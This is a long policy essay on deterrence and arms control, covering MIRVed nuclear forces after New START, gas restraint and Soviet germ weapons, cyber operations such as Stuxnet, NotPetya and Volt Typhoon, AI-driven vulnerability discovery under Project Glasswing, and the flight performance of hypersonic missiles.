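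Supporters of uploading mainly want enough warheads to deter Russia and China together. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer, 2026) argues that the Trump administration would be right to upload. The Arms Control Association doubts that Russia would accept a smaller force than the American one, and notes that Russia could keep its missile production lines running for a few more years.

The exchange calculation is another reason for caution about putting more warheads on land-based missiles. An attacker that sends two warheads at each of 400 American silos uses 800 warheads. If each missile carries one warhead, the attack can destroy at most 400. If the missiles carry 1,000 warheads in total, it can destroy more than it uses. Extra warheads on submarines at sea do not create this problem.

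China has so far used MIRVs less than it could. According to Kristensen and Korda, it had the technology by the early 1980s but first deployed it in 2014. It does not seem to have put MIRVs in its three new silo fields. Many silos with one warhead each are a poor target for a first strike, whatever Beijing's reasons for building them. India has recently fielded a missile that can carry MIRVs, and Pakistan and North Korea are trying to develop them.

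Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, of which 9,745 were in military stockpiles and 4,012 were deployed on missiles and aircraft. Russia's stockpile was about 4,400 and China's was about 620. These estimates will probably become less certain because the end of New START also ended official data on American and Russian deployments.

### Talks after the treaty

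On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits on weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) notes that China has less reason to accept limits because its arsenal is much smaller. Before the summit China had usually insisted that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. Xi did not repeat that demand in Shenzhen, but as of December no negotiations had begun.

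In *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposes that the three countries, with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles. Satellites could largely check a freeze on launchers, but the promise about warheads would be hard to verify, as was the MIRV ban proposed in 1970, and all the main powers have now tested MIRVs. *Life after New START* suggests that governments could exchange data without a treaty but would need one for inspections, mainly to give the inspectors legal immunity.

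## Why was gas withheld in the Second World War while germ weapons were built in secret?

The naval and missile treaties limited what rivals could build. By contrast, Germany, Britain and the United States all stocked gas during the Second World War but never started a gas war against each other. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty against making germ weapons, then secretly expanded its production of them.

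The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the first use of gas but left governments free to make and store it. When war began in 1939, Britain and Germany repeated their promises not to use it first. According to *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro, 1994), most governments expected a gas war anyway and prepared for one.

The restraint covered only fighting between armed opponents. In the same years, Germany murdered Jews and other prisoners with gas in its camps.

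### The threat of retaliation

Gas works best as a surprise. General Hermann Ochsner, who headed German chemical warfare, thought an attacker had the advantage even over an equally prepared defender, because the attacker could choose the time and place. But a surprise gas attack would not destroy the enemy's own gas, and Legro notes that a state did not have to use its gas or lose it. Whoever started a gas war could expect retaliation, and Winston Churchill made sure Germany knew this. *The Nazis Developed Sarin Gas but Hitler Was Afraid to Use It* recounts that in February 1943 he told his chiefs of staff that Britain would retaliate by "drenching the German cities with gas" if Germany used gas on the Russians.

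Germany also had tabun, a nerve agent that kills within minutes. On 15 May 1943 Hitler discussed gas with Otto Ambros, a senior chemist at the German company I.G. Farben. Ambros later described the meeting to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. He had reported that stocks of most gases were less than half of what the General Staff required. When Hitler asked what the other side was doing, Ambros replied that countries with plenty of ethylene could probably make more mustard gas than Germany. Hitler said that Germany at least had a monopoly on tabun, but Ambros answered that it was probably known abroad, and that Germany's enemies could soon copy it and produce far more.

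Ambros was wrong about what the Allies knew. They had never heard of tabun, according to HistoryNet's *Merciful Lie?*. The chemist Frank Dinan searched the chemical literature from 1896 to 1912 and found no mention of it, and the German patent was secret. Dinan suspects that Ambros misled Hitler on purpose. Ambros was a defendant when he testified, so he had a motive to present himself as a restraining influence.

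If the account is accurate, Germany held back partly because it wrongly believed the Allies had gas weapons equal to its own. That belief may not have been decisive, because the Allies did have large stocks of older gases that they could drop on German cities. Ambros also testified that Hitler himself did not want to use gas, although Goebbels, Bormann and Ley did. Those in favor raised the idea again in August 1944, again without success.

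### Armies that did not want gas

ACOUP's *Why Don’t We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (2020), a post on a history blog, offers the simpler explanation that gas does not work well for modern armies. German plans relied on fast armoured advances, but gas slowed troops, its munitions would have clogged supply lines, and its casualties needed intensive care. Hermann Göring said after the war that the German army depended on horses and had no gas masks that would fit them, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *The Military Conflict*.

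Even so, most armies thought gas had some use. After trials in December 1939, British officers called it "a potential weapon of great value". In 1944 British planners thought it might help break through German lines if the advance in Italy or France stalled. The half-million Allied troops on the narrow Normandy beachhead would have been an excellent target for German gas.

Legro (2000) writes in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?* that Germany did not have many of its newest agents in usable form when the war began. Its early victories and a growing shortage of raw materials then gave it less reason to invest in them. This lack of preparation helps explain Germany's restraint in 1940 better than in 1944, by which time it had filled 7,000 tons of shells and bombs with tabun.

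Legro mainly argues that military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight, determined which limits survived. Between the wars, governments had condemned three methods of war: submarine attacks on merchant ships, bombing of civilians, and gas. All three limits held at first, but only the limit on gas lasted. The German navy considered attacks on trade central to its work, and Britain's Royal Air Force believed that heavy bombing could win wars. No important service in either country valued gas that highly. British army officers disliked the civilian chemists and special companies that came with it, and the air force did not want gas to replace explosives in its bombers.

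The best evidence for this argument is how commanders reacted to accidents:

- In September 1939 Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło killed several Germans with mustard gas. The German high command assumed, correctly, that Poland's leaders had not ordered it. General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda.
- In the summer of 1941 German units reported five Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. Their superiors decided that the evidence was too weak and did not retaliate.
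- In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship in the Italian port of Bari that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The gas killed soldiers and civilians. The Allies censored the medical reports and blamed nobody.
- At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied gas store and a cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German believed him.

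By contrast, after German aircraft bombed London in August 1940, apparently by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin.

However, commanders who feared retaliation would have covered up these incidents too. Halder seems to have worried that publicity would start a gas war. Legro's best reply is Britain's response to Japan's use of gas in China. In 1942 Britain ignored strong evidence of it because a gas war might spread to India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence, which Legro attributes to their dislike of gas. But they took this position on 28 June 1944, three weeks after the Normandy landings, when Britain had much to lose if a gas war spread to Europe.

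### How strong was the taboo?

Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, argue that fear of retaliation alone cannot explain restraint. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops dug into caves on Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective and where, in their view, Japan could not have replied in kind. Deterrence also does not explain why governments feared gas more than firebombing, which killed far more people and which the enemy could also use in retaliation. They attribute the difference to a taboo, a shared belief that decent states do not use certain weapons.

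They trace the taboo partly to luck. The Hague conference of 1899 banned gas shells before anyone had made one, largely because delegates thought the ban unimportant. After the First World War, chemical companies seeking tariffs and gas-warfare departments trying to avoid closure exaggerated the danger of gas, which strengthened the case for a ban. At the Washington conference that limited battleships, Charles Evans Hughes persuaded the delegates to ban first use of gas, although his expert advisers had unanimously recommended treating gas like other weapons. The ban never took effect, but it became the basis of the Geneva Protocol.

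Other evidence from the Pacific suggests that the taboo was real but limited. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* reports a 1944 US Army survey of enlisted soldiers in Hawaii, in which 24 per cent favoured using gas first against Japan and another 67 per cent favoured it only in retaliation. Most soldiers accepted the rule against first use, but very few rejected gas altogether. In 1945 General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the Japanese. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, argues that a taboo can stop restraining leaders when it conflicts with another duty. The war ended before an invasion of Japan could test the taboo against gas.

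### Ethiopia and China

Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935–36, and Japan used it in China, but neither victim could retaliate with gas. EuropeNow's *Holding Their Breath* (2024) points out that both attackers held back against opponents who were able to.

Price and Tannenwald suggest another reason, which is that governments had linked the ban on gas with being "civilized" since 1899. The Hague declaration of that year protected only states that had signed it. Italy defended itself by claiming that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". The two explanations are hard to separate in Ethiopia and China, because in both cases the victim had no gas and the attacker looked down on it.

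The German-Soviet war is a better test. Nazi leaders despised the Soviet population and ignored most of the laws of war in the east, yet they did not start a gas war there. The Soviet Union could have retaliated. In 1938 its defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said publicly that it was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against an enemy that used them first.

Fear of retaliation therefore seems to be the strongest explanation for restraint between Germany and the Allies. Doubts about the value of gas and dislike of it made restraint easier, which probably helps explain why that restraint survived so many accidents when the limits on bombing did not.

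### A treaty without inspectors

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up germ weapons. He was under pressure over American use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years.

Britain had already given up its own programme and proposed a treaty that would ban research on germ weapons and allow on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). The resulting Biological Weapons Convention banned developing, producing and stockpiling germ weapons. States signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

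The Soviet Union had been working on germ weapons since 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the convention, its leadership approved a huge expansion. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian biotechnology enterprise. The programme had 40 to 50 facilities, including military and agricultural sites. At least seven or eight plants were ready to produce thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

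Accounts differ on where the Soviet Union would have used its germ weapons. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union stored hundreds of tons of anthrax for use against the United States and its allies. Leitenberg found no evidence of germ warheads for intercontinental missiles. The aircraft meant to deliver germ weapons could reach no part of the United States except Alaska, so he concludes that the likely targets were in Europe and China.

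The Soviet biological weapons programme could not deter anyone while it was secret. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks Soviet leaders accepted this because they wanted a technological surprise their enemies could not prepare for.

### What Soviet leaders believed about the Americans

Many Soviet officials doubted that the United States had ended its germ weapons programme. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American germ weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work was continuing. Officials who wanted a bigger Soviet programme could claim that the United States had moved its own into universities and private companies, and that claim was almost impossible to disprove.

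American intelligence encouraged this suspicion. It had been feeding the Soviet Union false information about chemical and germ weapons since 1965, and after November 1969 a double agent claimed that a secret American programme had survived. The White House and the CIA learned of the deception only in early 1971, and it stopped by the middle of that year.

Leitenberg concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. But according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the history he wrote with Zilinskas says that Soviet officials appear to have increased anthrax production because they wrongly believed the Americans were doing the same. Both could be true, since the deception might have influenced how much anthrax the Soviet Union made without being the reason for the programme.

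Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, but may not have told others. The decisions remain classified, so his account is partly informed guesswork.

Domestic ambitions seem to have mattered at least as much as fear. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetic engineering, a field in which Soviet science was far behind. He reportedly said that the party would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He persuaded the leadership that the Americans would probably use the new techniques to make weapons. Inspections in the United States might have weakened that argument, but he would still have wanted money for his research.

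### How the secret came out

In spring 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The plant then ran for several hours, releasing spores over the area. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, the Soviet government counted 96 cases and 66 deaths and blamed contaminated meat. The KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

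American intelligence suspected the plant, but the evidence was mostly second-hand. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA consulted the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who doubted that an accidental release had caused the deaths. Russian and American researchers traced the outbreak to the military site only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

Biopreparat stayed hidden until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the convention had been in force for more than fourteen years, far longer than the delay the repeated game would allow if each period were a year. Britain and the United States protested privately in May 1990. Internal documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) show that Soviet leaders chose to keep lying. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, had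 already opposed exchanging information with the Americans because it would contradict years of Soviet denials.

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had run an offensive germ weapons programme and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military laboratories, but the talks on access collapsed in 1996. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia withdrew Yeltsin's admission and claimed that the Soviet work had been purely defensive. In 2016 Zilinskas reported that the military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

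The threat of retaliation could deter a visible gas attack but not Biopreparat's hidden production of germ weapons. It may not reliably deter germ attacks either, because a deliberate release could be hard to tell from natural disease. When an outbreak occurred beside a military laboratory at Sverdlovsk, experts could not agree on its cause.

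## Why has rough equality in cyber tools not stopped cyber operations?

Most cyber tools are kept secret, so, like the secret Soviet germ weapons programme, they cannot deter a rival that does not know about them. Revealing them does not solve this, because a target that learns how a tool works can usually disable it. The United States, Russia and China still break into each other's networks, even though each knows that the others can do the same.

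### What rivals cannot show each other

A cyber operation often begins with a flaw in software that the target uses. The attacker writes code, called an exploit, that uses the flaw to get in. Once the software's maker learns of the flaw, it can issue a patch, and the exploit then fails on every machine that has installed the patch.

Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, contrast "clandestine capabilities" with ordinary weapons. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but if North Korea understood how the United States reportedly planned to disable its missiles before launch, it could repair the weak points. A government gets no deterrence from a tool like this while keeping it secret. A rival may not believe the tool exists without proof, and that proof may show the rival how to defend against it.

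States sometimes reveal secret capabilities. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long find that states are more likely to do so when they could duplicate the capability and when the rival might struggle to counter it. Many exploits fail the second condition because patching can take little effort. A state with a large stock might still use up one exploit to suggest that it has others.

Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, objects that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. The United States apparently did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. It let the Soviet Union learn that the aircraft worked but fed it false details about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter them. But stealth was hard to counter even for a rival that knew about it, and a software flaw is much easier to counter once known.

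Secrecy can also make war harder to avoid. Suppose two states look equally strong, and each would lose the equivalent of 5% of the stakes by fighting, whoever won. One has a secret way into the other's air defences, which raises its chance of winning from 50% to 70%. It expects war to yield 65% of the stakes, while its rival, unaware of the tool, still expects 45%. These add up to 110%, so no peaceful division can give both states what they expect from war. The stronger state could correct its rival's estimate by revealing the tool, but the rival would then fix the vulnerability and the odds would be even again.

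Retaliation also requires knowing whom to punish. Joseph Nye, in *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), quotes an American defence official who said that "a missile comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. When hackers stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia, but the US Justice Department later identified a criminal gang. Nye thinks the difficulty of identifying attackers is real but often exaggerated. Governments can combine technical evidence with other intelligence, and an attacker never knows how well its deception has worked. Convincing the public is harder, because releasing the evidence may expose a source.

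Even a victim that finds the intruder may not know whether the aim was spying or sabotage. Spies and saboteurs break in the same way, and Nye notes that it can be hard to tell what a piece of code is for before anyone uses it. He also doubts that a treaty could ban cyber weapons. Inspectors could hardly confirm that a state had no stockpile, and even if they did, the state could quickly build a new one.

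### The stability-instability paradox

In a 1965 essay, the political scientist Glenn Snyder suggested that a stable nuclear balance could make smaller conflicts more likely. If both sides are confident that neither will start an all-out nuclear war, each can risk a limited fight. This claim became known as the stability-instability paradox. But Snyder also thought that fear that a limited fight might grow should discourage both sides from starting one.

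The U.S. Army's *The Role of Cyber Conflict in Nuclear Deterrence* applies the paradox to cyber operations, and the record seems to fit it. Hurel and Mott (2025) note that there has been no "catastrophic nationwide cyber attack", although lower-level activity persists. Jon Lindsay, whom Nye quotes, concluded that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else."

Nuclear deterrence cannot be the whole explanation, however. Iran and Ukraine have no nuclear weapons, yet cyber attacks on them have also done far less damage than a war would. Large cyber attacks are difficult. Nye points out that the attacker may not fully understand the target's network, and cannot be sure when the attack will work or how long its effects will last. In the war it began in 2022, Russia had little reason to spare Ukraine's power grid, but its missiles have damaged the grid far more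 than its hackers have. This suggests that difficulty is a major reason there have been no catastrophic cyber attacks.

### Four operations below the level of war

**Stuxnet** was a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and became public in 2010. The plant's centrifuges were not connected to the internet, so the worm probably arrived on portable drives. It changed the centrifuges' speed while showing operators normal readings, and according to Nye it destroyed more than 1,000 of them. Most analysts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, and some think Iran retaliated by disrupting American banks' websites in 2012 and 2013. Many also blamed Iran for an attack that wrecked some 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. Stuxnet delayed Iran's programme but did not end it, and once the worm was discovered, software makers could fix the flaws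 it used.

**NotPetya** caused much more damage. In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid destructive code in an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The code looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files by paying. It spread far beyond Ukraine to companies such as the shipping line Maersk, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. It spread partly through an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and then lost to a leak. Microsoft had issued a patch three months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

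The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia eight months after NotPetya, and American sanctions followed. Michael Fischerkeller recalls in Gambrill and Schroeder's *Assumptions and hypotheticals* (2022), a collection of expert views, that NATO's cyber defence centre had earlier said a state was probably responsible but called for an international investigation. The allies did not treat NotPetya as an armed attack, although bombs that did the same $10 billion of damage would almost certainly have counted as one.

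**SolarWinds** was an espionage operation. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service hid code in updates to a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the hackers then broke into around 100 companies and nine federal agencies. They stole information but are not known to have destroyed anything. A security firm that was also a victim discovered the operation in December, about nine months after the first infected updates went out. In April 2021 the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats.

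**Volt Typhoon** is Microsoft's name for a Chinese state group that broke into American communications, energy, transport and water networks. Microsoft described the group in 2023, and in February 2024 American agencies said it had kept access to some networks for at least five years. They said its choice of targets looked like preparation for sabotage in a crisis rather than ordinary spying. No physical damage is known. China denied responsibility. The FBI removed the group's malicious code from hundreds of American routers, and the agencies told companies how to look for intruders.

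American officials had less to punish in this case than after NotPetya, but more reason to worry. It was unclear whether the intrusions were meant to stay hidden until a war over Taiwan, or to be found and so deter the United States from getting involved in one. Nye asked the same question in 2016 about earlier reports of Russian and Chinese code in the American power grid. A foothold cannot deter anyone while it is hidden, and a defender who finds it can remove it.

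Equality may also have failed to restrain espionage because the great powers prefer a world in which everyone spies, since each expects to learn more than it loses. In the earlier model's repeated game, each side would rather both hold back than both cheat. If the great powers instead prefer mutual spying, the payoff from mutual cheating (P) is higher than the payoff from mutual restraint (R), and a threat to spy in return would not deter them.

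### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

The United States accepted that governments steal each other's political and military secrets, but it objected to stealing trade secrets to benefit companies and said it did not do this itself. China did not recognise the distinction.

In May 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese military officers for commercial theft. China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. In summer 2015 the Obama administration signaled that it was considering sanctions. On 25 September, as Nye recounts, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The pledge had no inspectors or agreed penalties, and it did not cover other spying.

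In June 2016 the security firm FireEye reported that intrusions by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen by about 90 per cent in two years. The pledge can hardly explain all of the fall, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. The indictments may have contributed. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which probably made it harder for military hackers to steal for private clients. Some of the work then passed to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more skilled, so FireEye may have missed more of it.

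The improvement did not last. By late 2018 American officials said publicly that China had broken the pledge, and in December the Justice Department charged two hackers, whom it linked to the ministry, over a long campaign against technology companies. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and American tariffs had already imposed some of the economic harm that the United States had threatened to inflict through sanctions if the hacking continued.

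Nye thinks the threat of sanctions and the embarrassment of the indictments changed China's official position and perhaps its behaviour. That seems right for 2015, but China's pledge is weak evidence that parity deters. The United States said it had no commercial theft of its own to resume, so it could not threaten to retaliate in kind. Its leverage came from China's need for American trade.

### Deterrence or constant contact?

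Nye argues that governments have looked too narrowly for deterrence. He lists four ways to discourage a cyber attack:

- **Punishment** can take any form, including sanctions or military force. A victim can even punish an attacker it cannot identify by publishing the attacker's code so that everyone can block it.
- **Denial** means making attacks fail or cost more than they are worth. Good defences stop most unskilled attackers, though a major intelligence agency will probably still get in.
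- **Entanglement** means that the attacker would suffer from the damage too. A Chinese attack that shut down the American power grid would also hurt China's economy. North Korea has much less to lose.
- **Norms** make an attack costly to the attacker's reputation. Nye favours rules against certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime, over rules against certain kinds of code.

Of the ways to deter an attack, only punishment depends much on having weapons like the rival's, and a state can also punish an attack by other means. States with equal tools can also differ in how vulnerable they are. The United States depends so heavily on computer networks that a cyber exchange with a less connected country could hurt it more than its opponent, even if its own tools were better.

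Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett think deterrence is the wrong basis for cyber policy. Harknett said in C4ISRNET's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017) that deterrence succeeds when nothing happens, but cyberspace is "an environment of constant action". Their *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation* (2018) starts from the premise that networks connect rivals all the time. Software keeps changing, so new openings keep appearing and no advantage is permanent. A state that waits for an attack serious enough to punish will lose ground through many smaller ones.

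US Cyber Command, the military command for cyber operations, adopted a strategy called persistent engagement in 2018. Under this strategy, the command works against hostile hackers continuously and as close to their own networks as possible, hoping to make them put more effort into defence and less into attack. Fischerkeller and Harknett expected no uncontrolled escalation, because rivals were already competing below the level of armed conflict.

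Critics disagree about how new persistent engagement is. Alexander Klimburg complains that its supporters have not explained why deterrence failed, or whether it failed completely. In The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, Nye treats persistent engagement as a way to strengthen deterrence by making attacks require more resources. Nye's objection is persuasive, since this is a form of deterrence by denial.

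U.S. Cyber Command's strategy of persistent engagement has had mixed results at best. The SolarWinds operation came after the command adopted it, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions continued for years under it. The strategy may have prevented other operations, but the public has little evidence to judge by because Cyber Command has to protect its methods.

### Why cyber operations seldom escalate

For years most experts expected cyber operations to provoke increasingly violent responses. Erica Lonergan argues in Gambrill and Schroeder that war games, surveys, statistics and case studies provide little evidence for this. A cyber operation usually causes no deaths, and the attacker can deny responsibility, which gives the victim room to respond mildly. Leaders under pressure to act in a crisis may choose a cyber operation instead of an air strike. Lonergan writes in *The Cyber-Escalation Fallacy*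 that cyber operations can limit the risk of conflict as well as increase it.

Lonergan's argument fits the four operations, none of which led to a war. But it rests mostly on ordinary competition. Fischerkeller, who agrees with her about peacetime, warns in Gambrill and Schroeder that there is no evidence of the same restraint in a military crisis, when leaders have little time and expect war. Healey and Jervis (2020) likewise argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* that the effect of a cyber operation depends on the geopolitical situation.

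If American officials found an intrusion like Volt Typhoon in a network that controls ports during a confrontation over Taiwan, they could not tell whether the Chinese code was there to spy, to deter or to delay troops the next morning. They might also expect to lose their own secret access to Chinese systems soon. Each side would then have a reason to act before the other, as in the first-strike examples. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) treats a crisis between the two countries as the most likely place to find any escalation risk specific to cyber tools. No such crisis has occurred since these tools matured, so the peaceful record is weak evidence of how one would unfold.

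### What AI changes

Finding a serious software flaw used to take an expert days or months. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. The browser maker Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model.

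Experience also matters less. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in a website plugin with more than 40,000 users. It took six hours.

AI should help defenders most if they can find and fix flaws first, but repairs have been slow. By May, the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software, whose code anyone can read, had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. By November, the security firm VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Three weeks later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported 629 confirmed patches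 for 5,087 flaws in open-source projects. The two counts use different lists, but even in the higher one, about seven out of eight flaws had no confirmed patch.

Some findings were also duplicates or wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports. The security expert Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches odd and, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), criticised Anthropic for withholding details.

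So far criminals and spies do not seem to have made much use of the flaws that AI has found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 such flaws, or 1.3 per cent, about the same rate as for other flaws. VulnCheck's researcher concluded that AI was helping defenders more than attackers. However, his data cover only public flaws, so they would not include a flaw that an intelligence agency found with AI and kept for a war.

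Attackers are also getting faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Patches can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) describes a tool that automates this work. Suppose the slowest users take 30 days to install a patch and an attacker needs 20 days to build an exploit from it. Those users are exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attacker's time to one day, they are exposed for 29.

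AI favours whoever can act on a discovery first. Large technology companies can patch their own products quickly, but a water company with old equipment may take years. This fits Rebecca Slayton's argument in H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 10-6* that some kinds of attack have an advantage over some kinds of defence, but neither attack nor defence has an advantage everywhere. Two countries with equally good AI could still suffer very different amounts of damage.

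AI may also make it harder for a state to deter rivals by hinting at its cyber capabilities. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a developer whose AI agents found an unpatched flaw in open-source software when he had only a rough idea of what the flaw involved. A government that hints at what it can do may now give its rival enough information to find and fix the flaw it relies on. This probably applies less to military systems, since outsiders cannot read their code, but the rival can search its own systems with the same tools. An exploit that a state is saving for a war, or for sabotaging a rival's AI project, could stop working before the state uses it.

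## Have hypersonic missiles weakened deterrence?

Governments publicize their hypersonic missiles, unlike their cyber tools, which they keep secret. Vladimir Putin presented Russia's missiles in a speech in March 2018, China showed one at a Beijing parade the next year, and the Pentagon announces its successful tests. Each country knows roughly what the others have, but the three have not agreed on any limits designed for these weapons.

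Hypersonic weapons are missiles that fly faster than Mach 5 (five times the speed of sound, or about 1.6 kilometres per second) and can manoeuvre within the atmosphere. A hypersonic glide vehicle is launched on a rocket, separates from it and glides to its target. A hypersonic cruise missile uses an air-breathing engine and usually flies lower and more slowly.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), hypersonic gliders do not outrun warheads from medium- and long-range ballistic missiles, which also exceed Mach 5. People often assume that gliders are faster, but the difference is in the path. A ballistic warhead coasts through space on an arc that a defender can calculate in advance. A glider stays much lower and can turn, so the defender cannot be sure where it is going.

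### How fast and how visible they are

Tracy and Wright (2021), in *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, simulated a glider and a ballistic warhead of the same weight on the same rocket. They modelled the glider on the HTV-2, an American test vehicle. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, had used the HTV-2's test flights to estimate that its lift was 2.6 times its drag.

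The simulated glider started gliding ten minutes after launch, 3,100 kilometres from the launch site, at an altitude of 49 kilometres and a speed of 6.1 kilometres per second. Drag then slowed it. A glider that starts at 6 kilometres per second loses half its speed over 6,000 kilometres. Turning slows a glider further, because it has to roll, and part of the lift that was holding it up then pushes it sideways.

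A ballistic missile on its usual path climbs more than 1,000 kilometres above the Earth and takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. The glider takes a shorter path, and Breaking Defense's *Pentagon Hypersonics Director Rebuts Critics, Step By Step* (2021) puts its flight time in this model at 25 minutes. But the same rocket can send a ballistic warhead along a lower, flatter path and have it arrive before the glider.

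Tracy and Wright also estimated how well satellites could track the glider. Infrared sensors would detect the rocket's launch as they do any other, and could then see the glider itself because friction with the air heats its surface to well over 1,000°C at high speed. Early-warning satellites of a type the United States first launched in the 1970s could follow a glider that started at 6 kilometres per second for 19 minutes, during which it would cover about three quarters of its range. Newer satellites could follow it for almost the whole glide. By the time they lost it, it would be moving so slowly that it could reach only an area about the size of Pennsylvania.

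Michael White, who then directed the Pentagon's hypersonics research, accepted the intercontinental flight times but told Breaking Defense that they were not relevant because American gliders are meant for regional wars. In those wars, gliders would take 10 to 20 minutes to carry out strikes that take bombers and subsonic cruise missiles two hours or more. White also distinguished detecting a glider from tracking it precisely enough to guide an interceptor. Other critics objected that the HTV-2 last flew in 2011, never completed a full test and differs greatly from newer designs. Tracy replied that he had seen no evidence that the newer designs were much better.

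The flight-time result is solid, since even the Pentagon's director accepted it. The tracking result is less certain. Tracy and Wright had to infer the newer satellites' performance from a 2004 study of a similar, hypothetical system. Sayler (2024), in *Hypersonic Weapons*, quotes a Pentagon official as saying that hypersonic targets are "10 to 20 times dimmer" than what American satellites normally track. A dimmer target can still be bright enough to detect but is harder to track continuously.

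### Why each country wants them

Russia began research on hypersonic flight in the 1980s and sped it up after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Weapons* (2025) quotes Putin's warning that growing American defences would eventually cause the "complete devaluation of Russia's nuclear potential."

Existing US defences could not stop a full-scale Russian missile attack. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles. Even if every one destroyed a warhead, Russia could still land about 1,500 of the 1,550 that New START allowed it to deploy. But with the same success rate, the interceptors could stop most of the retaliation from a country with only 50 warheads left after a first strike.

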